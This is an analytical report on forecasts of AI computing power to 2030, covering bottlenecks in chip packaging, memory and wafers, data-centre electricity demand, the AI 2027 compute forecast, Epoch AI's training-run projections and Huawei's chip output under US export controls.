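Testing is another constraint that may not show up in chip counts. Tom's Hardware reports that a Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as a Hopper, and that a Rubin could take seven times as long as a Hopper. At that rate, testing the same number of Rubins as Blackwells would require about twice as many machines.

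### How the tightest limit moves

Every accelerator needs a processor, memory, packaging and a substrate, so the scarcest of these limits how many can be made. Suppose there is enough packaging for 10 million accelerators, enough memory for 12 million and enough processor wafers for 13 million. If packaging capacity grows by 50%, to 15 million, output rises by only 20%, to 12 million, because there isn't enough memory for more.

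The reported bottleneck has changed since 2023. De Vries-Gao considered CoWoS packaging the biggest bottleneck in 2023 and 2024. By January 2026 TSMC was citing its wafer supply instead, and later that year Nomura cut its forecast of Nvidia's rack shipments partly because of poor HBM4 memory yields. Packaging, wafers and memory can also limit output at similar levels, so easing one constraint may increase shipments only slightly.

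De Vries-Gao's method was therefore more reliable for 2024 than it would be for 2027. Packaging capacity will probably grow by 65–95% in 2027, but accelerator production will grow as much only if memory and wafer supplies keep up. A better forecast would estimate how many accelerators could be made with the supply of each component and use the lowest number.

### Why prices rise before shipments fall

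Factories run at full capacity during a shortage, so extra demand makes customers bid up prices but doesn't reduce the number of chips made. AI companies usually outbid other customers, either because an expensive component adds little to the cost of their equipment or because they earn enough from the equipment to cover the higher price.

If packaging a wafer costs $10,000 and the wafer yields 14 Blackwells, packaging costs about $714 per GPU. TSMC is reportedly considering raising prices for CoWoS packaging by up to 20%, which would add at most $143 to a GPU that sells for around $40,000. No serious buyer would cancel an order over that. Memory is a much larger part of the cost, but cloud companies have so far responded to higher memory prices by raising their budgets. Nvidia's supply commitments also reserve memory for AI before other buyers can bid for it.

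Makers of cheap phones and PCs can't absorb such price increases as easily, so their sales fall first. In January 2026 the investment bank Macquarie forecast that smartphone sales would drop 11.6% that year because of the memory shortage, according to Longport. TSMC said in October that higher component prices were hurting consumer markets.

Reallocating capacity from these products lets AI chip production grow much faster than the factories themselves, but only for a few years. Suppose that total capacity grows by 10% a year, that AI starts with a fifth of it, and that AI production doubles each year:

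| Year | Total capacity | Used for AI | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 2 | 110 | 40 | 70 |
| 3 | 121 | 80 | 41 |
| 4 | 133 | at most 133 | none |

AI production can't double again in the fourth year. Even if AI used all the factory capacity, its production would grow by only 66% that year, and after that only as fast as capacity, at 10% a year. A forecaster who looked only at the first three years would see no sign of the slowdown.

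This process is already well advanced at TSMC. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators as well as CPUs and networking chips, brought in 68% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones 21%. If TSMC replaced all of its smartphone business with high-performance computing, revenue from the latter would grow by about 31%. Demand for AI wafers has risen 82% a year since 2022, and at that rate it grows by 31% in less than six months. Revenue is only a rough guide to the number of wafers, but these figures suggest that most further growth in AI processors will have to come from new production lines.

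## Forecasts from electricity supply

Electricity supply can limit computing power even if factories make every chip that customers want. Researchers at the US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory forecast that data centres in the United States will use 649 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2024. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects about 1,000 TWh for the whole world. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile. The Berkeley researchers don't model limits on power supply, while the IEA allows for delays.

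### From racks to terawatt-hours

A rack's maximum power draw determines how large a grid connection it needs, and its average draw determines how much electricity it uses in a year. Take 100,000 of Nvidia's VR200 racks, which is near the top of the forecasts for 2027. At 225 kilowatts each, TrendForce's figure, the calculation is:

- Racks at maximum draw: 100,000 × 225 kW = 22.5 GW
- With 14% more for cooling and power losses: about 25.7 GW
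- Running flat out for all 8,760 hours of the year: about 225 TWh
- Running at 65% of maximum on average: about 146 TWh

The 14% comes from the Berkeley forecast, by Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, and the 65% is de Vries-Gao's assumption. Smith and colleagues assume a much lower average. They calculate it like this:

*average power = power when busy × utilisation + power when idle × (1 − utilisation)*

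The researchers expect servers that answer users to run at only 20% utilisation in 2030, because operators need enough of them for the busiest hours. An idle AI server draws 20% of its maximum power. If busy servers drew their full maximum, the servers that answer users would average 36% of maximum power, and training servers, at 80% utilisation, would average 84%. With a fifth of the power going to training, the average for all AI servers would be 46%, and the 100,000 racks would use about 102 TWh. The researchers' average is probably lower, because they also scale down the power of busy servers.

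The same racks could therefore use 102 TWh or 225 TWh, but they need a connection of about 25.7 GW either way. Average utilization of 20% also seems low while chips are scarce. Smith and colleagues cite a news report that Google claims "100% utilization" for eight-year-old TPUs, though that may only mean that none of the chips is unused.

### The American forecast

Smith and colleagues build their forecast from equipment shipments, not from the plans of electricity companies, and buy most of the shipment data from IDC. They use these data to calculate the installed base of servers, assuming that AI servers last five years and counting each tray in an NVL72 rack as a server. They multiply the number of servers by the average power per server, add the power used by storage and networking equipment, and then add cooling and power losses.

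| United States | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers of all kinds shipped | 5.9 million | 10.6 million |
| AI accelerators shipped | just over 7 million | 19 million |
| AI servers in use | about 4.2 million | nearly 19 million |
| Electricity used by data centres | 192 TWh | 649 TWh |
| Share of American electricity | 4.7% | 11.8% |

The researchers then change one or two assumptions at a time to see how much each matters.

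| Change in assumptions | Electricity in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 TWh | −11% |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| AI chips last four years instead of five | 590 TWh | −9% |
| Higher idle power and utilisation when answering users | 782 TWh | +21% |
| All the low assumptions together | 521 TWh | −20% |
| All the high assumptions together | 843 TWh | +30% |

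The biggest single change comes from how heavily the servers are used rather than their number. Heavier use raises electricity bills but doesn't require larger grid connections. To estimate the size of those connections, Smith and colleagues divide 649 TWh by the hours in a year, which gives an average of 74 GW, and assume that data centres use half of their connection capacity on average. American data centres would then need 148 GW of connections in 2030, an increase of 17.4 GW a year from 2024.

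Their forecast is close to one by the consultancy McKinsey and within the range of roughly 390–800 TWh given by EPRI, an American electricity research institute. It is about 50% above the roughly 430 TWh that the IEA projected for the United States in early 2025. The IEA used a broadly similar method, so Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments.

Those assumptions have been unstable. Recent editions of the shipment forecasts cut the number of accelerators expected in 2030 by as much as half, while revenue forecasts rose because the industry was moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive chips. The figures in the laboratory's previous report, from 2024, now look slightly too high for recent years, partly because analysts lowered their counts of GPUs shipped in 2023 and 2024. This comparison is a weak test of the earlier report because the newer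 figures are also modelled.

The new forecast may be too low, because its shipment data date from late 2025, before most of the increases in spending plans. If about three-quarters of the 26 million accelerators that DIGITIMES expects worldwide in 2027 went to the United States, the country would reach the forecast's 2030 level three years early.

The weakest assumption is that power per chip will barely rise. IDC counts future high-end GPUs as multiples of Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of their dies, and Smith and colleagues assume that power rises in proportion. But a VR200 rack draws 50% more power than a GB300 rack, although both hold 72 GPUs with two processor dies each. Some other assumptions inflate the forecast, such as counting all the world's custom chips as American. Still, if every chip gets power, 649 TWh is more likely to be too low than too high.

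### The IEA's global projection

In April 2026 the IEA estimated that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh in November, and that AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* reports that the agency uses data on AI server shipments and satellite images of 93 large AI sites.

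The IEA lowered its projection to allow for shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment. Its figure for 2030 is only 6% above the roughly 945 TWh it projected in 2025, although forecasts of AI spending have risen sharply since then. In April it expected electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple in five years, which is average growth of about 25% a year, half the 2025 rate of 50%.

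The American forecast is hard to reconcile with the IEA's global one. Smith and colleagues estimate that American data centres used about 234 TWh in 2025, so reaching 649 TWh would add 415 TWh, or 81% of the 515 TWh that the IEA expects the whole world to add. Yet in 2025 the IEA expected the United States and China together to account for almost 80% of global growth, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

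The IEA's projected growth in data-centre capacity may also be too small to power the chips that other forecasters expect. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) reports that the agency puts current capacity at 120 GW and expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it for AI. That would add about 22 GW of AI capacity a year. Nvidia's expected shipments for 2027 could alone draw 18–27 GW at full load, before cooling, and Google, Amazon and others will ship more chips than Nvidia. Retiring old chips won't free much power, because companies shipped so few before 2023. Either developers will build data centres faster than the IEA expects, or many chips will go unused until there is enough power to run them.

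### Queues, transformers and permits

TrendForce thinks most American power markets can generate enough electricity for the data centres already approved. Delivering it is harder, especially on the grid that PJM operates across much of the eastern United States. A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, according to Panorama's *I data center per l'IA sono pronti ma restano al buio*.

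Equipment is also slow to arrive, with the average wait for a large transformer reaching about two and a half years by mid-2025. *The IEA Weighs in*, by currentclimatedp, reports that the wait for gas turbines is about five years and that manufacturers are wary of building many new factories. Turbine orders rose by 70% in 2025, so a turbine ordered now may not arrive until 2031.

The size of the connection queues is a poor guide to the shortage, partly because the queues include solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as data centres. WAM's *IEA* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting worldwide, about 20 times the data-centre capacity that the IEA expects the world to add by 2030. The data centres planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would overwhelm the local grids if they were all completed, but the IEA doesn't expect developers to build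 every one.

Local opposition could stop some projects altogether. Many residents blame data centres for higher electricity bills, although the IEA says its analysis doesn't yet show a clear relationship between the two. A data centre can lower other customers' bills if it uses spare grid capacity and pays its share, but may raise them if the grid operator has to build new lines for it.

Chen and colleagues compared six large companies' projected 2030 data-centre demand with each region's generating capacity and rated Texas among the places best able to absorb it. But in August 2026 the state paused approvals for data-centre projects. A statewide ratio of demand to generating capacity doesn't account for whether the power lines to a particular site can carry the load, or whether regulators can process the applications.

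A pause like this has little immediate effect on chip shipments, because most chips delivered in 2027 will go to sites that developers started years ago. The 93 sites that the IEA tracks had reached 17 GW by September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW when complete. The remaining 33 GW could power nearly 130,000 VR200 racks and their cooling. Most projects that can't get approval now would not have needed chips until 2028 or later.

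### Ways around the grid

Developers can generate electricity on site, usually from gas. According to TRT Haber, by August 2026 American companies had planned about 180 GW of gas plants linked to data centres, compared with 11 GW in Canada and 4 GW in the rest of the world. Most of these plans are far from completion. In the spring, developers were building only 5.6 GW of the 70 GW they had proposed to build on site.

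On-site power also needs spare generators for breakdowns and sudden changes in load. The IEA estimates developers must install 30–70% more capacity than the data centre needs. It expects 15–27 GW of on-site gas by 2030. If that figure refers to generating capacity, it would support data centres drawing 9–21 GW. This is at most about a sixth of the capacity the agency expects the world to add. Some companies use jet engines instead of ordinary turbines, but these are also in short supply.

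Flexible demand looks more promising because it needs less new equipment. A data centre can get connected sooner by agreeing to draw less power from the grid when it is under strain, for example by running on batteries or pausing some of its work. A data centre that switched off completely for 100 hours a year would lose about 1% of its computing time, far less than it would lose by waiting a year for a connection. The IEA estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could let up to 1,600 GW of the projects in the queues connect in the near term.

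Data centres would also need less connection capacity if they used it more fully. If American data centres used an average of 60% of their connection capacity instead of 50%, the 649 TWh in the Berkeley forecast would require about 124 GW of connections instead of 148 GW. The difference of about 24 GW is more than a year of the expected growth.

Companies can also build in other countries. Chen and colleagues think Japan and Australia could absorb new data centres fairly easily, while in Ireland demand from the six companies could approach half of local generation. But the shortage of transformers and turbines is worldwide, and the IEA notes that data centres in conflict zones have been attacked.

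### Idle chips and cancelled orders

Delays in power supply postpone the use of chips, but they reduce chip sales only if buyers change their orders. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. Panorama reports that finished data centres are without power while they wait for connections, though it doesn't name any. Microsoft's quarterly spending on short-lived assets still nearly doubled in the year to September 2026. Higher prices explain some of that increase, but Microsoft didn't respond to its idle chips by cutting its total spending on hardware.

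Buyers can afford to leave chips idle for a short time while they wait for power. If a VR200 rack costs $7.8 million and lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $130,000, so a three-month delay wastes 5% of the price. During a shortage, a buyer may accept that loss rather than give up its place in Nvidia's queue. It can also send the chips to another site.

The problem is harder when the wait keeps getting longer. In the following invented example, the power new chips need grows by 30% a year, but the power available at new sites grows by only 10%.

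| Year | Needed by new chips | Available at new sites | Chips waiting at year end | Wait for the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 GW | 20 GW | none | none |
| 2 | 26 GW | 22 GW | 4 GW | 2 months |
| 3 | 34 GW | 24 GW | 14 GW | 6 months |
| 4 | 44 GW | 27 GW | 31 GW | 13 months |

Buyers probably won't accept a wait of much more than a year, because Nvidia will have a better chip by then. If the next generation improves on Vera Rubin as much as Vera Rubin did on Blackwell, about 2.3-fold per unit of electricity, a company whose site is a year late would do better to postpone its order and install the newer chips.

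In the example, buyers would reach that point about three years after power first became the limit. If they then ordered only as many chips as new sites could run, shipments in the fifth year would fall by a third, from 44 GW to 29 GW. To also clear the backlog, they would have to buy no chips for a year. Real buyers would probably see the problem coming and slow their orders earlier, which would make the fall gentler.

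Smith and colleagues say that companies order chips six months to two years ahead, so buyers have already placed many of their orders for 2027. Power shortages are therefore more likely to leave chips idle that year than to reduce shipments. Shortages could start to reduce shipments in 2028 or 2029, especially if chip factories expand faster than the grid.

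## Projections of total AI computing power to 2030

Money, factories and electricity can each limit how much computing power AI developers get, and a few researchers have combined all three in a single long-range projection. The projections that can already be checked have been about right or too low, but several forecasters expect growth to slow after 2027 or 2028. If computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 2 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, compared with roughly 430–660 million if growth slowed as these forecasters expect.

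### The AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the world's AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman systems by the end of 2027.

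Dean multiplied two growth rates to estimate that total AI computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year. He expected the performance of each square millimetre of silicon to improve 1.35-fold a year, in line with the historical trend, and the total area of AI chips to grow 1.65-fold a year. He based the area estimate on packaging and high-bandwidth memory capacity, which he thought would each double every year, but he expected newer chips to be harder to make, which would cancel part of the gain.

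The table compares his totals with Epoch AI's estimates, in millions of H100-equivalents. The 2024 figure follows from Epoch AI's finding that the total tripled in 2025, and the 2026 figure is an extrapolation.

| End of year | Added that year (Dean) | Total (Dean) | Total (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 8.5 | about 7 |
| 2025 | 11 | 18 | about 20 |
| 2026 | 25 | 40 | about 50 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | |

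Dean's starting figure was slightly too high and his growth rate slightly too low, so his total for 2025 was only about 10% too low. The actual total is now further above his projection. From 50 million at the start of 2027, it would only need to double to reach 100 million by the end of that year. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, it would reach that level around September.

The forecast has done well partly because it hardly depends on the rest of the scenario. The main exception is that Dean expected AI companies in 2027 to design specialised chips with the help of their own models, which raised his estimate of the average chip's performance per area that year from 2.2 to 2.4 times the H100's. Without this assumption, his total for 2027 would be about 95 million.

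### Who would have the computing power

Dean also divided the 100 million between companies. He expected Microsoft, Google and Amazon to own 18% each, Meta and xAI 9% each, and China's four largest internet companies a combined 8%. But many owners rent out their chips, so he made a separate forecast of who would use them. For Google, Meta and China, the table includes only work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Dean assumed for illustration that OpenAI would be the leading company.

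| User | Share, end of 2024 | Share, end of 2027 | H100-equivalents, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% | 20 million |
| Google (AGI work) | 6% | 16% | 16 million |
| xAI | 2% | 12% | 12 million |
| China (AGI work) | 2–3% | 12% | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% | 11 million |
| Meta (AGI work) | 4% | 6% | 6 million |

Dean expected the combined share of AI computing power held by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to rise from 11% to 43%. Epoch AI's research page *AI scaling* puts it at 20–30% in 2025. Steady growth would have brought it to about 17% by the end of that year, so their share was growing faster than Dean expected.

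They are also spending faster. Dean expected the leading company to spend $40 billion on computing in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was spending at almost that annual rate in the third quarter. Epoch AI also cites an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027, which is close to the 10 GW that Dean forecast for the leading company in December of that year.

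Dean's forecast of who would own the chips is harder to judge. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Dean forecasts that the first four will own 63% in 2027, and he counts Oracle among smaller American owners that will together hold 9%. For his forecast to be right, the five companies' combined share would have to stop rising, and probably fall, as xAI and the leading lab built more of their own data centres.

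### What Dean got wrong

Dean thought processor wafers were very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. AI accelerators had used at most 3% of TSMC's 5- and 3-nanometre capacity in 2023, and he calculated that they would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if production doubled every year. But by January 2026 TSMC was calling these wafers the main bottleneck. His projected total has still been right so far, so the mistake matters more for the years after 2027.

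Spending has also been higher than Dean expected. He forecast $600 billion for AI data centres in 2026, but TrendForce expects nine cloud companies to spend $957 billion on capital expenditure of all kinds. Dividing spending by the computing power added that year gives about $24,000 per H100-equivalent in Dean's forecast and $32,000 using TrendForce's figure. The gap is smaller for AI alone, because some of the $957 billion is for ordinary servers, but higher memory prices have probably made computing power more expensive than he assumed.

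A shortage of electricity is the most likely reason for the forecast to fail in its final year. The forecast has the power needs of AI data centres rising by 33 GW in one year, from 29 GW in 2026 to 62 GW in 2027, while the IEA's projection implies about 22 GW of new AI capacity a year. Chips can be delivered before there is power to run them, so the world could own 100 million H100-equivalents on time and still be unable to run them all.

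### From 2027 to 2030

Dean expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to around 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, the computing power shipped would then grow 1.7-fold a year. Shipments would rise from his figure of 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027 to about 100 million in 2028, 170 million in 2029 and 290 million in 2030. The total would reach roughly 660 million, without subtracting retired chips.

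Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's work, is more pessimistic. It projects that shortages of EUV lithography machines will slow growth in total computing power from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031. If the rate falls by the same amount each year, a total of 50 million at the end of 2026 would grow to 100 million by the end of 2027 and about 430 million by the end of 2030.

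Europe 2031 also reports that in 2025 the AI Futures Project projected 435 GW of AI computing in 2030. That figure now looks implausible because, on the IEA's numbers, all the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, will have a capacity of about 240 GW by then.

### Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of training runs

An older and better-known projection concerns the size of a single training run. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI examined whether the computing power used to train the largest models could keep growing about fourfold a year, and concluded that a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point.) That is about 10,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, which took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2 by about the same factor.

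Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow. It assumed that training would last two to nine months and that one company could use 10–40% of the available chips or AI data-centre power.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power across many American sites | 2–45 GW | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
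| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² |

Tokens are the short pieces of text or other data that a model processes. Latency matters because each training step takes a minimum amount of time no matter how many chips a developer has, so only a limited number of steps fit into a few months.

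The power calculation starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4×10²⁵ FLOP and 27 megawatts:

- A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger.
- By 2030 chips should do four times as much work per unit of electricity, 8-bit arithmetic should double that, and training should last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24.
- The run therefore needs about 200 times as much power as Llama did, or roughly 6 GW.

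Epoch AI expected American data-centre capacity to grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030, with 60 GW going to uses other than AI. If the largest AI company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for one training run, that run would have about 8 GW.

The estimate of total capacity now looks much too low. The Berkeley researchers expect American data centres to need 148 GW of connections in 2030. If other uses still take 60 GW, the same shares would give the largest company about 23 GW, nearly four times what the run needs. OpenAI's planned 8 GW campus in Ohio would be larger than the biggest site Epoch AI thought likely by 2030.

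There would probably be enough chips too. Epoch AI's central estimate was that one company could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to a run of 9×10²⁹ FLOP. At that ratio, a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would need about 22 million, only 5% of the world's total in 2030 even if growth slows as Europe 2031 expects. Epoch AI expected power to become the limiting factor before chips, but so far shortages of wafers and memory have limited chip supply.

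The analysis considers whether such a run is technically possible, not whether anyone would pay for it. Money has turned out to be less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2024. A more serious problem is that developers now have many other uses for their chips, such as experiments, generating training data and answering users. Dean expects training runs to take 40% of the leading company's computing power until 2027, then 20% by the end of that year. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP might therefore never happen, even if it is feasible in 2030 and total computing power grows as fast as Epoch AI expected.

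*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, and that developers will run out of natural text at around the same time. If training compute now grows fourfold a year, it would then grow only 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year. Better hardware alone would provide about that much growth, so the prediction is close to assuming that spending on training stops growing.

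### What a slowdown would do to AI progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay AI progress. It measures progress by time horizon, a statistic from the research organisation METR. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

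Their argument has three steps. A model's horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute, and become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas. If compute grows more slowly, training runs and algorithms therefore both improve more slowly, and the model gives a simple rule:

*future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)*

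Growth here is a continuous rate, so halving it makes the doubling time twice as long. For example, if compute has been quadrupling every year and slows to doubling every year, a horizon that doubled every seven months will take 14 months to double.

To project compute growth, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They converted dollars into operations by assuming that hardware would keep improving at its 2018–2025 rate. In this projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate.

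| Milestone | Reliability | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |

The slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them comes after it. Suppose the doubling time rises from seven months to 21 at the end of 2028. A milestone still one doubling away at that point arrives 14 months late, and one four doublings away arrives almost five years late.

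The evidence for the date of the slowdown is weak because it comes from a budget that one company, OpenAI, made in 2025. Companies have usually announced higher spending as each year approached, and OpenAI may have projected slower growth for 2029 and 2030 only because it hadn't yet planned those years in detail.

### Does better software depend on compute?

The more important assumption is that compute determines how fast algorithms improve. This is hard to test with historical data because compute, research staff and time horizons all grew at fairly steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Time horizons would therefore have tracked compute even if growth in research staff had been the real cause.

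Whitfill and colleagues tested another part of the model, the link between training compute and the horizon, by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, since each family uses the same algorithms throughout. Multiplying compute by ten lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold, and the relationship was roughly steady across four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. If the levelling off is real, the delays would be much longer, with one-week tasks at 50% reliability arriving seven years late instead of two.

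In a variant of the model, algorithmic progress depends on researchers as well as compute. OpenAI's staff has been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued while compute growth halved, the growth of the horizon would fall by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model.

That check is less reassuring now that AI systems do some of the research. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month. Spending isn't the same as useful research, but if AI made effective research labour grow fivefold a year, then by the same formula, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about a third. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage of compute would limit how many of them a company could use.

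Time horizons have already grown faster than the paper's starting trend, in which they double every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates, including one by the UK AI Security Institute, are about four months. METR estimated a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Doubling every seven months from there would have given the best model in February 2026 a horizon of about six and a half hours, but Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, reached about 12 hours.

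It's hard to explain this acceleration by compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's compute and time horizons had grown at almost the same rate, so doubling time horizons every four months would require compute to grow about eightfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Because hardware is also improving, their computing power is growing perhaps four- to sixfold a year. These figures include the cost of serving customers, so they are an imperfect test, but they suggest something besides compute has sped up progress since 2024.

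If AI time horizons kept doubling every four months from 12 hours in February 2026, they would reach a month of work, about 167 hours, in mid-2027. AI would pass that milestone before a slowdown in 2028 began, and the predicted four-year delay wouldn't happen. METR can't confirm that the trend is continuing, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The 2026 measurements also can't show whether a slowdown in 2028 would have the predicted effect.

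### If spending stops growing

Spending on AI chips can't keep growing at its present rate for long, but computing power would keep rising after spending levelled off. If spending is constant, the computing power shipped each year grows at the same rate as performance per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year, after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36–66%. Performance per dollar rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell. The estimate covers only chips, and the cost of servers and buildings could make the improvement slower for a whole data centre.

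Rubin seems to be keeping up this pace despite its high price. Its racks have 3.5 times the computing power of Blackwell's at about 2 to 2.3 times the price, so a dollar buys 1.5 to 1.8 times as much computing power. If the two products are about 15 months apart, that is an improvement of 41–59% a year.

The next table shows what would happen if computing power grew 2.5-fold in 2027, spending on chips then stayed flat in real terms, and chips lasted five years.

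| Year | Shipped (million H100-equivalents) | In use at year end (million) | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 50 | 2.5-fold |
| 2027 | 75 | 125 | 2.5-fold |
| 2028 | 112 | 235 | 1.9-fold |
| 2029 | 167 | 396 | 1.7-fold |
| 2030 | 248 | 631 | 1.6-fold |

The installed base would grow fivefold in three years without any increase in annual spending. Its growth rate would eventually settle at 49% a year.

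The result depends more on the rate of improvement than on how long chips last. If the improvement rate is 36% a year, the total for 2030 is about 530 million, and if it is 66%, the total is about 780 million. If chips lasted three years instead of five, the total at the central rate would also be about 530 million.

These totals are close to the 660 million that follows from Dean's assumptions about wafers. Limits on money and on factories could therefore each lead to similar computing power in 2030, about a third of what 2.5-fold annual growth would produce.

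A fall in spending wouldn't necessarily reduce shipments of computing power. With computing power per dollar improving by 49% a year, shipments would stay constant only if real spending fell by a third each year. A slump would probably also cut prices. Nvidia keeps about 72% of its revenue after production costs. If competition reduced that margin to 50% and costs stayed the same, its prices would fall by 44% and the same budget would buy 79% more chips.

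Buyers could also switch to custom chips. In Epoch AI's data, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e buys about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on a GB300. The comparison favors the TPU because it uses the price Google pays its supplier, which excludes any profit Google would charge an outside customer. Still, if custom chips made up a larger share of purchases, the same spending would buy more computing power.

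Flat spending on AI chips might not ease demand on the electricity grid. Epoch AI found that chips became about 28% more energy-efficient each year from 2010 to 2024. If that continued while performance per dollar improved by 49% a year and spending stayed flat, each year's purchases would need about 16% more power than the last. But Nvidia expects to earn $40 billion per gigawatt from Rubin, compared with $25 billion from Blackwell, so the same spending would buy Nvidia products that need 38% less power.

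## Forecasts of Chinese chip output and the effect of export controls

Forecasts of how many AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 range from 250,000 to more than 5 million, but most imply less than 5% of the total computing power of Nvidia's chips. The difference matters because the United States limits the sale of AI chips to China, and the case for doing so depends on how many China can make itself. These export controls are the main rules now affecting chip shipments.

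### How many chips Huawei can make

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), a comparison by an American think tank that favours the controls, gives two cases for Huawei's output. In the middle case, Huawei makes 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. In the high case, it makes twice as many in each of those years. Nvidia's output grows by 50% a year, from 4.5 million chips in 2025 to 10.1 million in 2027.

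*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), forecast that Huawei's output would fall from 805,000 chips in 2025 to 250,000–300,000 in 2026 because the company would run out of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The report estimated that Huawei could make over 5 million with unlimited memory. Epoch AI has since estimated 1.5 million for 2026, which is also the number Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

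The table converts these forecasts to computing power. It counts Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, as 0.8 H100-equivalents and its successor, the 950, as 0.5. For the SemiAnalysis rows, the last column uses Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

| Forecast | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents | Share of Nvidia's output |
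|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, 2026, Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 | 0.8 | 200,000–240,000 | 1% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2026, middle | 1 million | 0.65 | 650,000 | 2% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million | 0.59 | 880,000 | under 4% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2026, high | 2 million | 0.65 | 1.3 million | 4% |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026, unlimited memory | 5 million | 0.8 | 4 million | 17% |
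| Council on Foreign Relations, 2027, middle | 2 million | 0.5 | 1 million | 1% |
| Council on Foreign Relations, 2027, high | 4 million | 0.5 | 2 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, 2028, Chinese HBM only | | | about 1 million | 1% |

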